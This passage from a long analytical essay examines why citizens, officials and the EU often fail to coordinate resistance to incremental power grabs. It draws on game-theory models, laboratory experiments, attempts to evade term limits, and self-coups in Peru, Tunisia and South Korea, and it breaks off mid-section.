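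Weingast applies the game to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs with Tory support and kept his throne. His brother James II threatened the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders of both parties joined in overthrowing him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things a king could not do, so each party had some idea of which royal acts the other would resist.

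However, repetition makes this outcome possible, not certain. In another equilibrium of the repeated game, the ruler goes on attacking A with B's support for ever. Cason and Mui point out that Weingast lets the groups respond to what happened in earlier rounds but overlooks that the ruler can do the same, by punishing any group that helps the other. If B challenges him on A's behalf, he can make B the next victim, and B has no guarantee that A will help in return.

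### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had students at an American and an Australian university play the game for money, with neutral labels instead of words like "ruler" and "victim". The 522 participants included some from sessions in an earlier study. When players met new partners every round and could not communicate, the rulers committed violations 92.5 percent of the time after the first twenty rounds. When the same three people played together for fifty rounds, the figure was 67.4 percent. In matches that could end after any round, and lasted eight rounds on average, it was 87.9 percent, which was not significantly lower than among strangers.

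The students who played rulers soon learned to divide their subjects. In the first ten rounds, when a ruler attacked both groups, they successfully resisted together 69 percent of the time. After that, more than 95 percent of violations targeted only one group. The rulers also punished disloyalty. In nine of the eight-round matches where the ruler committed violations in nearly every round, only the favoured player resisted the first attack. In eight of those nine, the ruler attacked that player next.

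Cason and Mui then shuffled the labels every round so that a ruler could not tell which player had resisted him. Favoured players resisted 30.2 percent of the time, up from 12.8 percent, and the rate of successful joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. Many favoured players seem to have been unhappy with the theft all along but kept quiet for fear of being next.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in Venezuela, where in 2004 the government gave officials across the bureaucracy a list of several million people who had signed the petition for a recall vote against Chávez. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and two co-authors matched the list with household surveys. They found that after its release, the earnings of people on it fell by about 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 points, losses that could deter people from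 signing another petition.

Letting the two subjects communicate helped more reliably than letting them get to know each other through play. In some sessions they could privately send each other a one-word message about whether they intended to resist. This lowered the rate of violations in every version of the game, to 44.3 percent among trios who stayed together. The message from the player who was profiting mattered most. When only the victim announced that she would resist, joint resistance followed less than 4 percent of the time. When both did, it followed 48 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the version. It never followed in the 461 cases where neither announced resistance.

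Letting players write whatever they liked, instead of choosing between two set messages, worked better still, raising joint resistance from 15 to 58 percent (Cason and Mui 2015). The result does not seem to depend on people deciding alone. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui 2015), small groups in each role produced the same rates of resistance and violations as individuals did.

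The stakes were small, and three students in a laboratory can coordinate far more easily than millions of citizens. The favoured players who resisted also gave up money to do so, which means they already disliked the theft. Talking let them find the victim and act with her. Nothing in the experiments suggests that talking changes the mind of somebody who is content with her share, and in a real power grab such people may be the majority.

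### What each has to know about the others

Suppose instead that nobody has been bought off. Two groups both want an order dismissing judges withdrawn. Each gains 2 if both challenge it and loses 3 if it challenges alone. If a group puts the chance that the other will join at *p*, then challenging is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. If both groups put *p* at 0.5, neither challenges, and the actual chance of success is zero rather than the one half each had estimated.

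Both groups have read the order and know what it is for, but at first each expects the other to stay at home. Then a friend writes to A that B is just as angry and would march if A did. The friend has sent B the same letter about A, but A doesn't know this and thinks there is only an even chance of it. A reasons that B will stay at home without a letter, so the chance that B will march is at most one half, which is below the 0.6 A needs to march. B reasons the same way, so nobody marches even though each now knows that the other objects.

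Suppose A then finds out that B did get the letter, while B remains unsure whether A got one. B still thinks the chance that A will come is at most one half, so B stays at home. A can follow B's reasoning and stays at home too. Each further private reassurance settles one doubt but leaves another about what the other person knows. If the friend had read both letters aloud in the town square with everyone present, no such doubt would have remained. The contents would have been common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that others know them, and so on. A newspaper that everyone reads can create common knowledge, but whispered conversations may not, even if everyone learns the same fact from them.

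In practice people need only enough confidence that others will come, not the endless chain. They need less when being in a crowd makes each person safer. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, mention reports that Syria's government ordered its snipers to shoot ten people at each protest. In a crowd of a hundred that is one person in ten, and in a crowd of ten thousand it is one in a thousand.

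An election result is one of the few political facts that everyone sees and knows that everyone else has seen. In the model by Little and colleagues, an election only reveals how popular the leader is, and no authority enforces the result. Leaders who get less than half the vote can still find it best to step down, because citizens treat 50 percent as the threshold for protesting in large numbers against a loser who stays. The rule works only because people expect others to act on it. This may partly explain why Chávez accepted his narrow defeat in the December 2007 referendum. Little and colleagues find that such a rule can hold only if results are informative and citizens are not too polarized, and an incumbent can undermine both conditions.

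A law that changes how judges are appointed breaks no numerical limit that citizens can all recognize. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that law can restrain people even without a strong state behind it, as long as ordinary citizens punish the same acts, for example by refusing to deal with offenders. To do this, citizens need a shared standard of what deserves punishment and an institution that can state it publicly and clearly. In most democracies, the highest court does this for the constitution. An incumbent who gains control of the court removes both a body that could overrule him and the one institution whose ruling all his opponents might have treated as the signal to act.

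An incumbent can weaken coordination without breaking any rule. In *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, Ingham (2025) considers what he calls acts of uncertain legitimacy, which are compatible with democracy although not everyone recognizes this. Some citizens protest such an act and others do not. Those who do not may sincerely think the act is fine, or they may be partisans who would accept anything, and their neighbours can't tell which.

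Take two neighbours, Anna and Béla, who will each join a protest only if they think the other is more than 60 percent likely to come. Anna is 80 percent sure that Béla is principled and would resist a plain breach of the rules by any party. Otherwise, he is a loyalist who would never resist. The government does something that half of principled people would consider a breach, and Béla does not protest. All loyalists and half of principled people would have stayed at home, so Anna's confidence that he is principled falls to 40 in 60, or 67 percent. After he stays at home for a second act of the same kind, it falls to 50 percent. The government then commits an unmistakable breach. Béla is willing to protest, but he has lost confidence in Anna in the same way, so they both stay at home.

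Ingham calls this sowing seeds of doubt, and it gives an aspiring autocrat a reason to look for disputes over unclear rules. It also gives democrats a reason to avoid such disputes even when they are in the right, though Ingham accepts that restraint is sometimes the wrong choice because it damages democracy in other ways. The theory is new, and he offers it as an argument about mechanism. Researchers have yet to test whether people in Hungary or Turkey lost faith in each other for this reason or because of the fear and dislike that other researchers have measured.

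Erdoğan's opponents did find ways to show themselves to each other. In the summer of 2017 Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the leader of Turkey's main opposition party, walked from Ankara to Istanbul to protest the jailing of one of his party's legislators. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the rally at the end of the walk. The government did not give way. Three days later Erdoğan told foreign investors that his government was using the state of emergency to step in wherever there was a threat of a strike. By then, Turks who objected could hardly have believed they were alone, but they had reason to doubt that a large crowd could make the government do anything.

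### Staying home because others will go

Free riding, as well as failure to coordinate, can keep an angry public at home. If enough people turn out to save the courts, everyone benefits, including those who stayed home. Suppose a citizen values independent courts ten times as much as she values avoiding a day's protest. She gains by going only if her presence raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. In a crowd of a hundred thousand, her presence raises that chance by almost nothing. The incentive to free ride is as strong for people who are certain the protest will succeed as for those who are certain it will fail.

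Both problems keep citizens at home, but news that many others will protest has opposite effects. It makes a citizen who fears being alone more likely to go, and a free rider, who thinks the others can manage without her, less likely. Weingast's game has no free riding because it has only two groups and a challenge fails unless both join. In a real country no single citizen is indispensable, so a model that treats each group as one player explains little about how the millions within it come to act together.

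In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and three co-authors tested which reaction people have. Each year on 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China, opponents of the government marched for democracy. Before the 2016 march, the researchers asked more than 1,200 students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought planned to, and paid bonuses for accurate guesses. About 17 percent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen part of the sample this figure, and afterwards they asked everyone whether they had gone.

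Students who had underestimated how many of their peers would march became less likely to march themselves once they learned the true number, while those who had overestimated it became more likely to. This is the pattern free riding would produce, and the opposite of what most models of protest assume. If it held everywhere, publicizing how many people object to a power grab would keep some of them at home.

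The result is evidence against the simple explanation that people fail to act because they underestimate each other, but it comes from a kind of protest in which coordination matters less. The march was annual and peaceful, and a student ran little risk by joining it in 2016, so safety in numbers hardly mattered. Nobody expected one year's march to bring down the government, so there was no number of marchers at which it would suddenly succeed. The experiment also rests on few marchers, since only around 3 percent of the students went, or about three or four dozen people.

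Events in Hong Kong three years later look different. On 9 June 2019 a very large crowd marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. An even larger crowd marched a week later, although the government had suspended the bill the day before, and in September the government withdrew it. The large turnout at the first march did not persuade people that they could leave the protesting to others. But police had used tear gas and rubber bullets between the two marches, so anger at the police may have brought people out, and one can't separate the effect of that anger from the effect of the first crowd's size.

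Later experiments also give mixed results. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Leonardo Bursztyn, Cantoni and their co-authors offered some Hong Kong students money to attend the 2017 march and help estimate the crowd's size. Those who received the offer were more likely to march again the following year, without pay, but only if enough of their classmates had also received it. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022), Anselm Hager and his co-authors gave supporters of a right-wing and a left-wing movement in Germany high or low estimates of turnout before rival demonstrations. Expecting a larger crowd on their own side made the right-wing supporters less willing to attend and the left-wing supporters more willing. Hager and his co-authors think that people on the left cared more about being with others.

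So people don't always react to the size of a crowd in the same way. Someone who wouldn't join a crowd of strangers may join if a friend is going. Three studies are too few to support a general rule, but their results are compatible with the idea that coordination matters most where protest is dangerous and where success depends on reaching some critical size.

### Officials, judges and party members

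The people best placed to stop an incumbent are often a small group. Hungary's new constitution passed in April 2011 with 262 votes, four more than the 258 needed for a two-thirds majority of the 386 members of parliament. It would have failed if five legislators from the governing parties had changed their votes, but one or two rebels would have ended their careers without stopping it.

Five legislators can talk over dinner, so they should find it much easier to coordinate than five million voters. If legislators in the governing party did not rebel, that is some evidence that they did not want to. No one has shown that even five of them privately objected. Weingast's game suggests another reason for their loyalty. They are in B's position, since the leader is taking power from others and sharing some of it with them.

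Officials further down face a harder version of the problem because they are more numerous and less sure of each other. A minister can replace one administrator who refuses to carry out an unlawful order, but cannot replace all of them if they all refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that laws can help if everyone knows them and knows that others do too. An administrator who receives an order that plainly breaks a well-known law can expect her colleagues to refuse as well. Publicizing human rights laws may therefore restrain a government by changing what its staff expect of each other, even if no court enforces those laws.

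Officials also have to guess whether the leader will stay in power. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that civil servants and police have a reason not to comply with unlawful acts if they expect a later, law-abiding government to refuse to enforce them. Suppose an official gains 4 by obeying if the leader survives, but loses 6 if he falls and his successor reverses her actions. Obeying is in her interest if she thinks the chance of his fall is below 40 percent. If all officials think it is 30 percent, they all obey, which makes him safer. If a scandal persuades them that it is 50 percent, they stop obeying, which may bring him down.

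A leader who rewrites the election rules also gains a hold over his own officials, because they no longer expect a successor. Officials in Hungary would also have seen that those who went along with the early retirement of judges lost little by it. Many of the replacements kept their posts even after two courts had ruled against the retirements.

*Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes a further difficulty for elites. They need to deter the ruler from abusing his power, but they rely on that same power to discipline members who break ranks. If they weaken him, they lose the means of holding each other to their agreements.

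In March 2017 Luisa Ortega Díaz, Venezuela's attorney general and a longtime supporter of Chávez, publicly denounced Supreme Court rulings that stripped the opposition-led legislature of its powers. The court soon reversed some of the rulings, and large protests were already under way, so any other senior officials waiting for a signal had one, but few followed her. In August a new assembly made up of government supporters dismissed her, and she fled the country. A public signal like hers is not enough when other officials are satisfied, are afraid, or have more to lose from a change of government than she did. Soldiers face the same kind of choice when a president orders them to close a legislature.

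### The European Union and Hungary

The governments of the European Union could talk to each other freely, had excellent lawyers, and did not risk jail. They had also been warned about Hungary since 2011. But for most of the following years, they had no rule that let a large majority of them act.

Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty offers two procedures against a member state that threatens the union's values. In the milder one, four fifths of the other governments can declare a clear risk of a serious breach, but this carries no penalty. In the stronger one, a large majority of governments can suspend some of the offender's rights, including its vote, but only after the leaders of all the other member states agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. In 2012 José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission, called Article 7 the "nuclear option", and the Commission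 was reluctant to use it.

The Commission first used the milder procedure in December 2017, against Poland. The European Parliament started the same procedure against Hungary on 12 September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. The motion needed two thirds of the votes cast. It had 69 percent if abstentions were left out but only 65 percent if they were counted, so Hungary went to court. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that abstentions do not count.

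By then it was clear that the stronger procedure would lead nowhere. Orbán had promised to veto any sanctions against Poland, Poland's government had promised to do the same for him, and one veto was enough. Unanimity is hard to reach even without such pacts. If each of 26 governments is 95 percent likely to agree, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 26 percent. Some legal scholars proposed acting against both countries at once so that neither could protect the other, but the governments never tried it. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after Law and Justice lost power in Poland. By then Orbán had a new protector in Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, who had said that January that he would never agree to punish a country for defending its sovereignty.

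The vetoes do not explain why the governments never voted under the milder procedure, which needed only 21 of the other 26. Instead, they held hearings with Hungarian ministers year after year. This looks more like a coordination failure. A government that called a vote and lost would have given Orbán a victory and made an enemy of him, while one that won would have gained only a declaration. But several governments may not have wanted to act, because they sympathized with Orbán or needed Hungary's vote on other matters, and without a vote there is no way to know how many.

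The EU made more progress once it turned from suspending members' rights to suspending their funds, because that required a smaller majority. In 2020 it adopted a regulation that lets governments suspend EU funds by qualified majority, roughly 55 percent of the states with 65 percent of the population, when breaches of the rule of law endanger the union's budget. Hungary and Poland held up the seven-year budget in protest, and the other leaders won their consent by promising not to apply the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The court upheld it in February 2022. In April, two days after Orbán won his fourth election in a row, the Commission announced that it would use the regulation against Hungary.

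In December 2022 the governments suspended 6.3 billion euros, less than the 7.5 billion the Commission had asked for. As part of the same bargain, Hungary dropped its veto on an 18-billion-euro loan to Ukraine. The Commission withheld billions more under other rules until Hungary met conditions on corruption, the courts and civil rights.

This pressure had some effect. In 2023 Hungary's parliament strengthened the judges' council that oversees court administration, a change that years of criticism had not produced. That December the Commission judged the reform sufficient and made about 10 billion euros available again. It did so the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. He left the room while the other leaders approved the talks. The European Parliament suspected a trade and took the Commission to court.

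By Hungary's April 2026 election, more than seven years after the Parliament's vote, the governments had still not voted on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach. The EU was withholding more than 15 billion euros from Hungary. Hungarian ministers still voted on everything that came before the Council, including sanctions against Russia, which any one member state can block.

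## Why small steps are harder to resist than one large one

EU governments held hearings on Hungary for years, and no single Hungarian law forced them to decide whether to vote. Citizens face the same difficulty when their own leader weakens the checks on his power a little at a time. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding* (2021), studied episodes in sixteen countries and argue that the gradual pace itself helps the leader, along with the polarization that brings him to office and the legislative majority that passes his laws. They find that gradual abuses divide the opposition and keep it off balance. Backsliding took place in all sixteen countries, so the cases can't show whether the same leaders would have failed if they had moved faster.

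A gradual pace could help an executive seize more power in at least three ways. People may never get a clear signal to act. Each step may be too small to be worth a fight. And each step may weaken the people who would resist the next one.

### Five small steps

Suppose a leader plans five steps, each of which will do a citizen 2 units of harm. Resisting, for example by joining a long strike, does her 5 units of harm. Successful resistance stops the current step and all later ones but does not undo earlier ones. If the leader took all five steps on one day, the citizen would face 10 units of harm, and resisting would be worthwhile as long as it had a better than even chance of success.

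No single step is worth resisting for its own sake, because she would lose 5 by resisting and save at most 2. Her decision at step one therefore depends on what she expects to follow. Suppose resistance has a 0.9 chance of success, and the leader will go on to take the other four steps with probability *p*. Resisting then saves her 0.9 × (2 + 8*p*) on average, which is more than the 5 she would lose only if *p* is above 44 percent.

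By step four the leader has replaced judges and his friends have bought newspapers, so the chance of success is down to 0.3. Only two steps remain, and she can save at most 4. Her expected saving is 1.2, so resisting isn't worthwhile even if she is certain of what is coming. The table gives the other steps, assuming that the chance of success falls by 0.2 with each step.

| Step | Chance that resistance succeeds | Most she can save | Expected saving if she is certain of the later steps | How sure she must be for resistance to pay |
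|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 8 | 5.6 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | Never pays |
| 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | Never pays |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | Never pays |

Now suppose she puts *p* at 30 percent at step one, 60 percent at step two and 100 percent at step three, because honest reformers rarely go that far. Each time, *p* is below the threshold, so she never resists and loses the full 10, even though she made no miscalculation. Small steps let the leader exploit first her doubt about his intentions and then her weakness.

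Waiting would be dangerous even if resistance did not weaken over time. If the chance of success had stayed at 0.9 throughout, resisting at step three would have been worthwhile only if she were at least 89 percent sure that the remaining steps would follow. At step four it would not have been worthwhile even if she were certain, because she would already have suffered three of the five losses. Waiting for proof would be safe only if resistance were still strong enough to win and a late victory could restore what the earlier steps had taken. In Hungary, the rulings in favour of the retired judges came too late to undo the earlier losses.

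The chance of 0.9 also assumes that everyone turns out, but people who see the same step can disagree about what will follow. Suppose half the citizens put *p* at 60 percent and half at 20 percent, and that resistance by half the country succeeds half the time. The worried half would resist if everyone else did, because resisting would then be worth about 6.1 to them. But the other half stay home, which cuts that value to 3.4, so the worried half stay home too. If a single step cost everybody 10, there would be no future steps to disagree about. The Common Reader's *How Democracies End*, a review of Adam Przeworski's work, notes that backsliding has no single moment of rupture like Pinochet's overthrow of Allende. People who would all object to the whole plan may therefore object at different times, with too few objecting at any one time to stop it.

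A leader can also make a step seem smaller by first threatening a larger one. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Grillo and Prato in which voters judge a policy partly by comparison with what they expected. When the leader attacks a check on his power, voters expect the worst. If he then chooses a milder policy, they are relieved and reward him. A fairly moderate leader may therefore attack democracy with the intention of backing down. In this model, stronger democratic values among voters can encourage the tactic, while polarization makes it less useful. Hungary's small concessions on its media law briefly had a similar effect on the European Parliament in 2011.

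### How one step makes the next easier

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask why people do not react in time to a series of steps that will end in catastrophe for them. The voters in their model see and understand every step. Each time the leader tilts the rules, he becomes more likely to stay in office even if voters want him gone. At first, an electoral defeat would certainly remove him. If each step halves the chance that a defeat removes him, he survives a defeat half the time after one step, three times in four after two, and seven times in eight after three.

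An example shows why voters who care only about policy put up with this. Suppose they want a policy of 0, the leader's policy is 0.4, and his challenger is an extremist at −1. If their loss is again the square of the distance, they lose 0.16 under the leader and 1 under the challenger. Removing the leader would make them worse off by 0.84 this term. In return, they would keep the ability to replace him later with somebody who shares their views, which would make them better off by 0.16 a term. They would need more than five terms under that better leader to make up the loss. They therefore keep the incumbent while good challengers are rare. When a good challenger finally appears, they vote for the challenger, but the incumbent will probably stay in office anyway.

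An unpopular leader's manipulation is self-reinforcing. Voters expect him to manipulate later elections, so they turn against him even when the challenger is worse, which gives him more reason to manipulate now. This model treats the electorate as a single player, so the leader's growing advantage is enough to defeat even voters who always act together.

Opposition parties can lose their ability to deter the leader in a similar way. In a 2022 model by Helmke and co-authors, two parties refrain from rigging elections because each expects the other to retaliate once it is back in office. This restraint lasts only if neither party could gain much by rigging and both could rig about equally well. If a leader's first step gives his party a lasting advantage, for example through a new electoral map, he has less to fear from retaliation when he takes the next step.

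Even honest judges with secure jobs may let a leader gain power step by step. Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023), in *Executive absolutism*, model an executive who repeatedly claims more authority and a court that can stop her permanently with one ruling. The court worries that she will misuse the authority, but it also wants her to be able to deal with emergencies, so it always finds it worthwhile to allow some more. Howell and colleagues report that competitive elections do not fundamentally change this.

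A modest claim can open the way to a larger one because refusing the larger claim leaves the earlier power in place. Suppose judges let a president move money between ministries during a flood, and a year later he asks to do it in any crisis. If they refuse, he still has his flood powers. The judges are now choosing between the power he already has and a somewhat wider one, rather than between the old budget rules and a president who ignores them.

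This result depends heavily on the assumption that a refusal is permanent. Real judges can reject a claim today and accept a similar one in a real emergency, which should make refusing easier. Concessions need not be permanent either. Colombia's Constitutional Court let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term after his allies amended the constitution, but refused him a third in 2010.

### Lines that everyone can see

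A bright line is a rule so clear that everyone can tell when somebody breaks it. The standard example is a presidential term limit, because anyone can count the years. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) contrasts term limits with vaguer promises such as free speech. China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution without amending it. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of staying beyond ten years, the party amended the constitution first, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favor.

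A bright line helps citizens act together because each can expect the others to recognize the same breach, as the two groups in Weingast's game must. Crossing one can also reveal more about the leader's plans. Suppose citizens think there is a 20 percent chance that he plans all five steps, and that otherwise he is an honest reformer who will stop after one. If his first step is to enlarge the highest court, and honest reformers do this half as often as leaders who want unchecked power, the chance that he plans the rest rises to 33 percent, still below the 44 percent at which resisting becomes worthwhile. If his first step is to lift his own term limit, and honest reformers do this only a tenth as often, the chance rises to 71 percent. Even if both acts do the same immediate harm, citizens have good reason to resist only the lifting of the term limit.

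Much depends on how early the leader has to break the rules openly. A president limited to two five-year terms can spend up to ten years appointing judges and officials before he reaches that limit. In the example, citizens gain nothing from becoming certain of the leader's plans at step four. Paraguay's constitution allows a president only one five-year term, so a president who wants to stay longer has to reveal his plans sooner.

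### Attempts to get around term limits

Versteeg and colleagues studied what happened when presidents reached their term limits between 2000 and August 2018. They found 234 such cases in 106 countries and 60 attempts to evade the limit, six of which would have benefited a past or future president instead of the current one. They describe the attempts as about a third of all cases, though 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter. They put the share at about half outside the strongest democracies.

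None of the 60 ignored the constitution and stayed in office. An earlier study counted nine leaders who did so between 1870 and 1993. In this century, presidents have looked for legal ways to stay, and about two thirds of them have succeeded.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
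| Having judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president expects to control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

The pattern broadly fits the idea of a bright line. An amendment is a public event that opponents can see coming, and 15 of 40 attempts failed. Presidents who made it unclear when their time was up, through a new constitution, a court ruling or a delayed election, succeeded 13 times out of 14. In Burundi, for example, Pierre Nkurunziza persuaded the Constitutional Court that his first term did not count. The numbers are small, however, and a president whose judges will rule that way may be hard to stop whatever method he chooses.

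Mass resistance defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Zambia and Nigeria the president's own party turned against him, and in Colombia the court blocked the attempt. Versteeg and colleagues think presidents often misjudge their support because people in repressive countries hide their opinions, so a small protest can grow very quickly. A proposal to let one man stay in office also gives parties, unions, students and churches a single thing to oppose together.

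In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes seemed to have the votes for a constitutional amendment that would let presidents run again. His party held majorities in both chambers, and two former presidents from opposition parties supported the amendment because they also wanted to run. After the Senate passed it, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one protester died. Only about 3,000 people protested in the capital, but the Catholic Church and associations of journalists also opposed the change. In a letter to the archbishop of Asunción, Cartes gave up his plan to run.

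Burkina Faso's Blaise Compaoré had already avoided presidential term limits twice by less conspicuous means. His government removed the original limit in 1997, and when a new one was adopted in 2000, he successfully argued that it did not cover his earlier terms. In 2014, after 27 years in power, he tried to amend the constitution again. Several prominent allies deserted him, tens of thousands of people protested, and a crowd burned the parliament. The army then forced him to resign.

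Popular resistance explains most failed amendments, but this does not show that resistance usually works. In Cameroon in 2008, opposition legislators boycotted the vote and protests turned into riots, but President Paul Biya's forces killed dozens of people and the amendment passed. The 60 attempts to evade term limits also do not show everything the limits achieve, because presidents who expect to fail may leave office without trying. On most of the 234 occasions, no one tried to evade the limit.

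Courts have rarely stopped presidents from evading term limits. Colombia's was the only national court to do so, though a regional court helped defeat one other attempt. Niger's Constitutional Court tried and failed. In 30 percent of the successful attempts, judges helped the president stay in office. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that people who want to defend a term limit should build a broad movement instead of relying on judges.

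All 16 proposals to abolish term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 proposals to add a single term failed, which seems to contradict the idea that smaller steps are easier. Versteeg and colleagues explain this by the kind of president who makes each proposal, since one strong enough to abolish the limit will usually do so. The perfect record also depends on how attempts are classified. In Malawi in 2002, a bill to abolish the limit fell three votes short of the two thirds it needed. President Bakili Muluzi's supporters then proposed one extra term, expecting the milder bill to pass, but it never got out of committee. Students, churches and foreign donors had had time to organize during the earlier fight, and business leaders joined them, so asking for less did not help.

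Smaller steps worked better for presidents whose first extension succeeded. Tajikistan's peace settlement limited the president to one seven-year term, which should have ended Emomali Rahmon's presidency in 2006. In 2003 he held a referendum that allowed him two more terms. In 2016, four years before those ran out, another referendum removed the limit. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan also began with a one-time extension, later changed the length of terms, and ended with no limit.

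A less demanding limit may be easier to defend. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave office for a while than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to return. While they are out of office, other politicians can build support. But the president may rule through his successor. That failed in four of the six attempts in the table, but it worked for Vladimir Putin, who handed the Russian presidency to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008 and took it back in 2012.

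In 2020 Putin went further with an amendment that reset the count of his terms, allowing him to stay until 2036. Russians voted on it in a single package with higher pension guarantees and many other changes. In the United States, Mulholland (2025) notes in *The Twice and Future President* that the Trump Organization has sold "Trump 2028" merchandise and that President Trump has suggested he is open to a third term. Versteeg and colleagues would not count this as an attempt without some concrete step, and they left out similar jokes Trump made in 2018.

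Recent events in Senegal suggest that courts can be a little more effective. President Macky Sall ruled out a third term in July 2023, after deadly protests. The following February he postponed the election to choose his successor, and the Constitutional Council overturned the delay within two weeks. Voters chose an opposition candidate in March.

In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's party began by dismissing all five members of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber on the day its new legislative majority took office in May 2021. Four months later, their replacements ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had appeared to forbid, and he won it easily in February 2024. The legislature abolished presidential term limits in July 2025 by 57 votes to 3, more than four years after the judges were dismissed.

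## Self-coups: the same visibility, different outcomes

A president who carries out a self-coup gives up the advantages of moving in small steps. He usually announces it on television, so the whole country learns of it the same day, and few people could mistake soldiers outside a parliament for routine reform. Yet people do not reliably stop the power grabs they can see. Self-coups succeeded in Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021, but failed within hours in Peru in 2022 and South Korea in 2024.

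### Peru, April 1992

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 as an outsider whose party held few seats in Congress. Peru was suffering from very high inflation and a Maoist insurgency, the Shining Path. In 1992 Congress resisted his demand for extraordinary powers against terrorism.

On the night of Sunday 5 April, Fujimori announced on television that he was "temporarily dissolving" Congress and reorganizing the courts. The army sent tanks to Congress, and soldiers detained opposition politicians and a prominent journalist. From half past ten that night until 7 April, soldiers occupied newspapers and broadcasters. Editors worked under military supervision and could not print the word "coup". The security forces used tear gas on a group of senators who tried to hold a session.

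Legislators still acted together. They voted to remove Fujimori and swore in his first vice-president, Máximo San Román, who had been abroad and knew nothing of the planned coup. Former president Fernando Belaúnde backed him, but the armed forces ignored San Román and he never governed. In November a group of officers tried to overthrow Fujimori but also failed.

The poll in which 71 percent approved of closing Congress also found 89 percent in favour of restructuring the courts. It was the only poll the government allowed to be published at the time, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Fujimori was probably still popular, since he won re-election in 1995 with about 64 percent of the vote.

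### Tunisia, July 2021

Kais Saied, a law lecturer without a party, won Tunisia's presidency in 2019 with more than 70 percent of the vote. By the summer of 2021 Tunisia had a severe outbreak of COVID-19, a weak economy and a parliament that many people despised. Protesters marched against the government on 25 July. That evening Saied appeared on television with senior army and police officers and announced that he was suspending parliament for thirty days, lifting its members' immunity and dismissing the prime minister. Crowds defied a curfew to celebrate.

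Soldiers surrounded the parliament building and, in the early hours of 26 July, turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, who led the largest party. He held a sit-in outside, where his supporters and those of President Saied threw stones at each other. Later that day the dismissed prime minister said he would hand over power. In a poll taken that week by Emrhod Consulting, a Tunisian firm, 87 percent of respondents supported Saied's decisions.

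Saied's act was less plainly illegal than Fujimori's. Article 80 of the constitution let a president take exceptional measures when the country faced imminent danger, but it also required parliament to remain in session. The Constitutional Court could have ruled on the conflict, but it had never been set up because politicians had not agreed on its judges.

Saied extended the thirty days indefinitely in August and began to rule by decree in September. On 30 March 2022, 116 of parliament's 217 members met online and voted to cancel his measures. He dissolved parliament the same day, and the authorities began to investigate the members who took part. In 2024 he won a second term with about 90 percent of the vote, after the authorities jailed or barred most of his serious rivals.

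### Peru, December 2022

Pedro Castillo, a rural schoolteacher, narrowly won Peru's presidency in 2021. His opponents in Congress soon tried to remove him for "moral incapacity", a vague ground that the constitution allows. They needed 87 of 130 votes and got 55 in March 2022. They scheduled another attempt for 7 December, but the day before, they probably still lacked the votes.

Shortly before noon on 7 December, Castillo announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and setting up an emergency government. He later said his ministers had not known. Several resigned almost at once, and his lawyer quit. The Constitutional Court declared that nobody owed obedience to a usurper, and the armed forces and police rejected his action in a statement. Congress met early and removed him by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Castillo set off for the Mexican embassy, but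 a police general ordered the officers driving him to take him to a police station instead. By mid-afternoon Congress had sworn in his vice-president, Dina Boluarte. In November 2025 a court sentenced Castillo to more than eleven years in prison for conspiring to commit rebellion.

Nearly twice as many legislators voted against Castillo as in March. Some of the new votes came from people who had put up with him until he openly breached the constitution. Others may have voted against him only because they thought he would lose power anyway.

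The public was more divided than Congress. In a poll by the Institute of Peruvian Studies, 53 percent disagreed with the attempt to dissolve Congress and 44 percent agreed. The large protests came after Castillo's removal, and many of the protesters wanted him released. Security forces killed dozens of people. Judges, legislators, ministers and officers had defeated Castillo before most citizens had time to act.

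### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's approval rating was between the high teens and low twenties, according to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, and the opposition controlled the National Assembly. Rumours that he was planning martial law had circulated in Seoul for months. In September a prominent retired general, Chun In-bum, wrote an article dismissing them as conspiracy theories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

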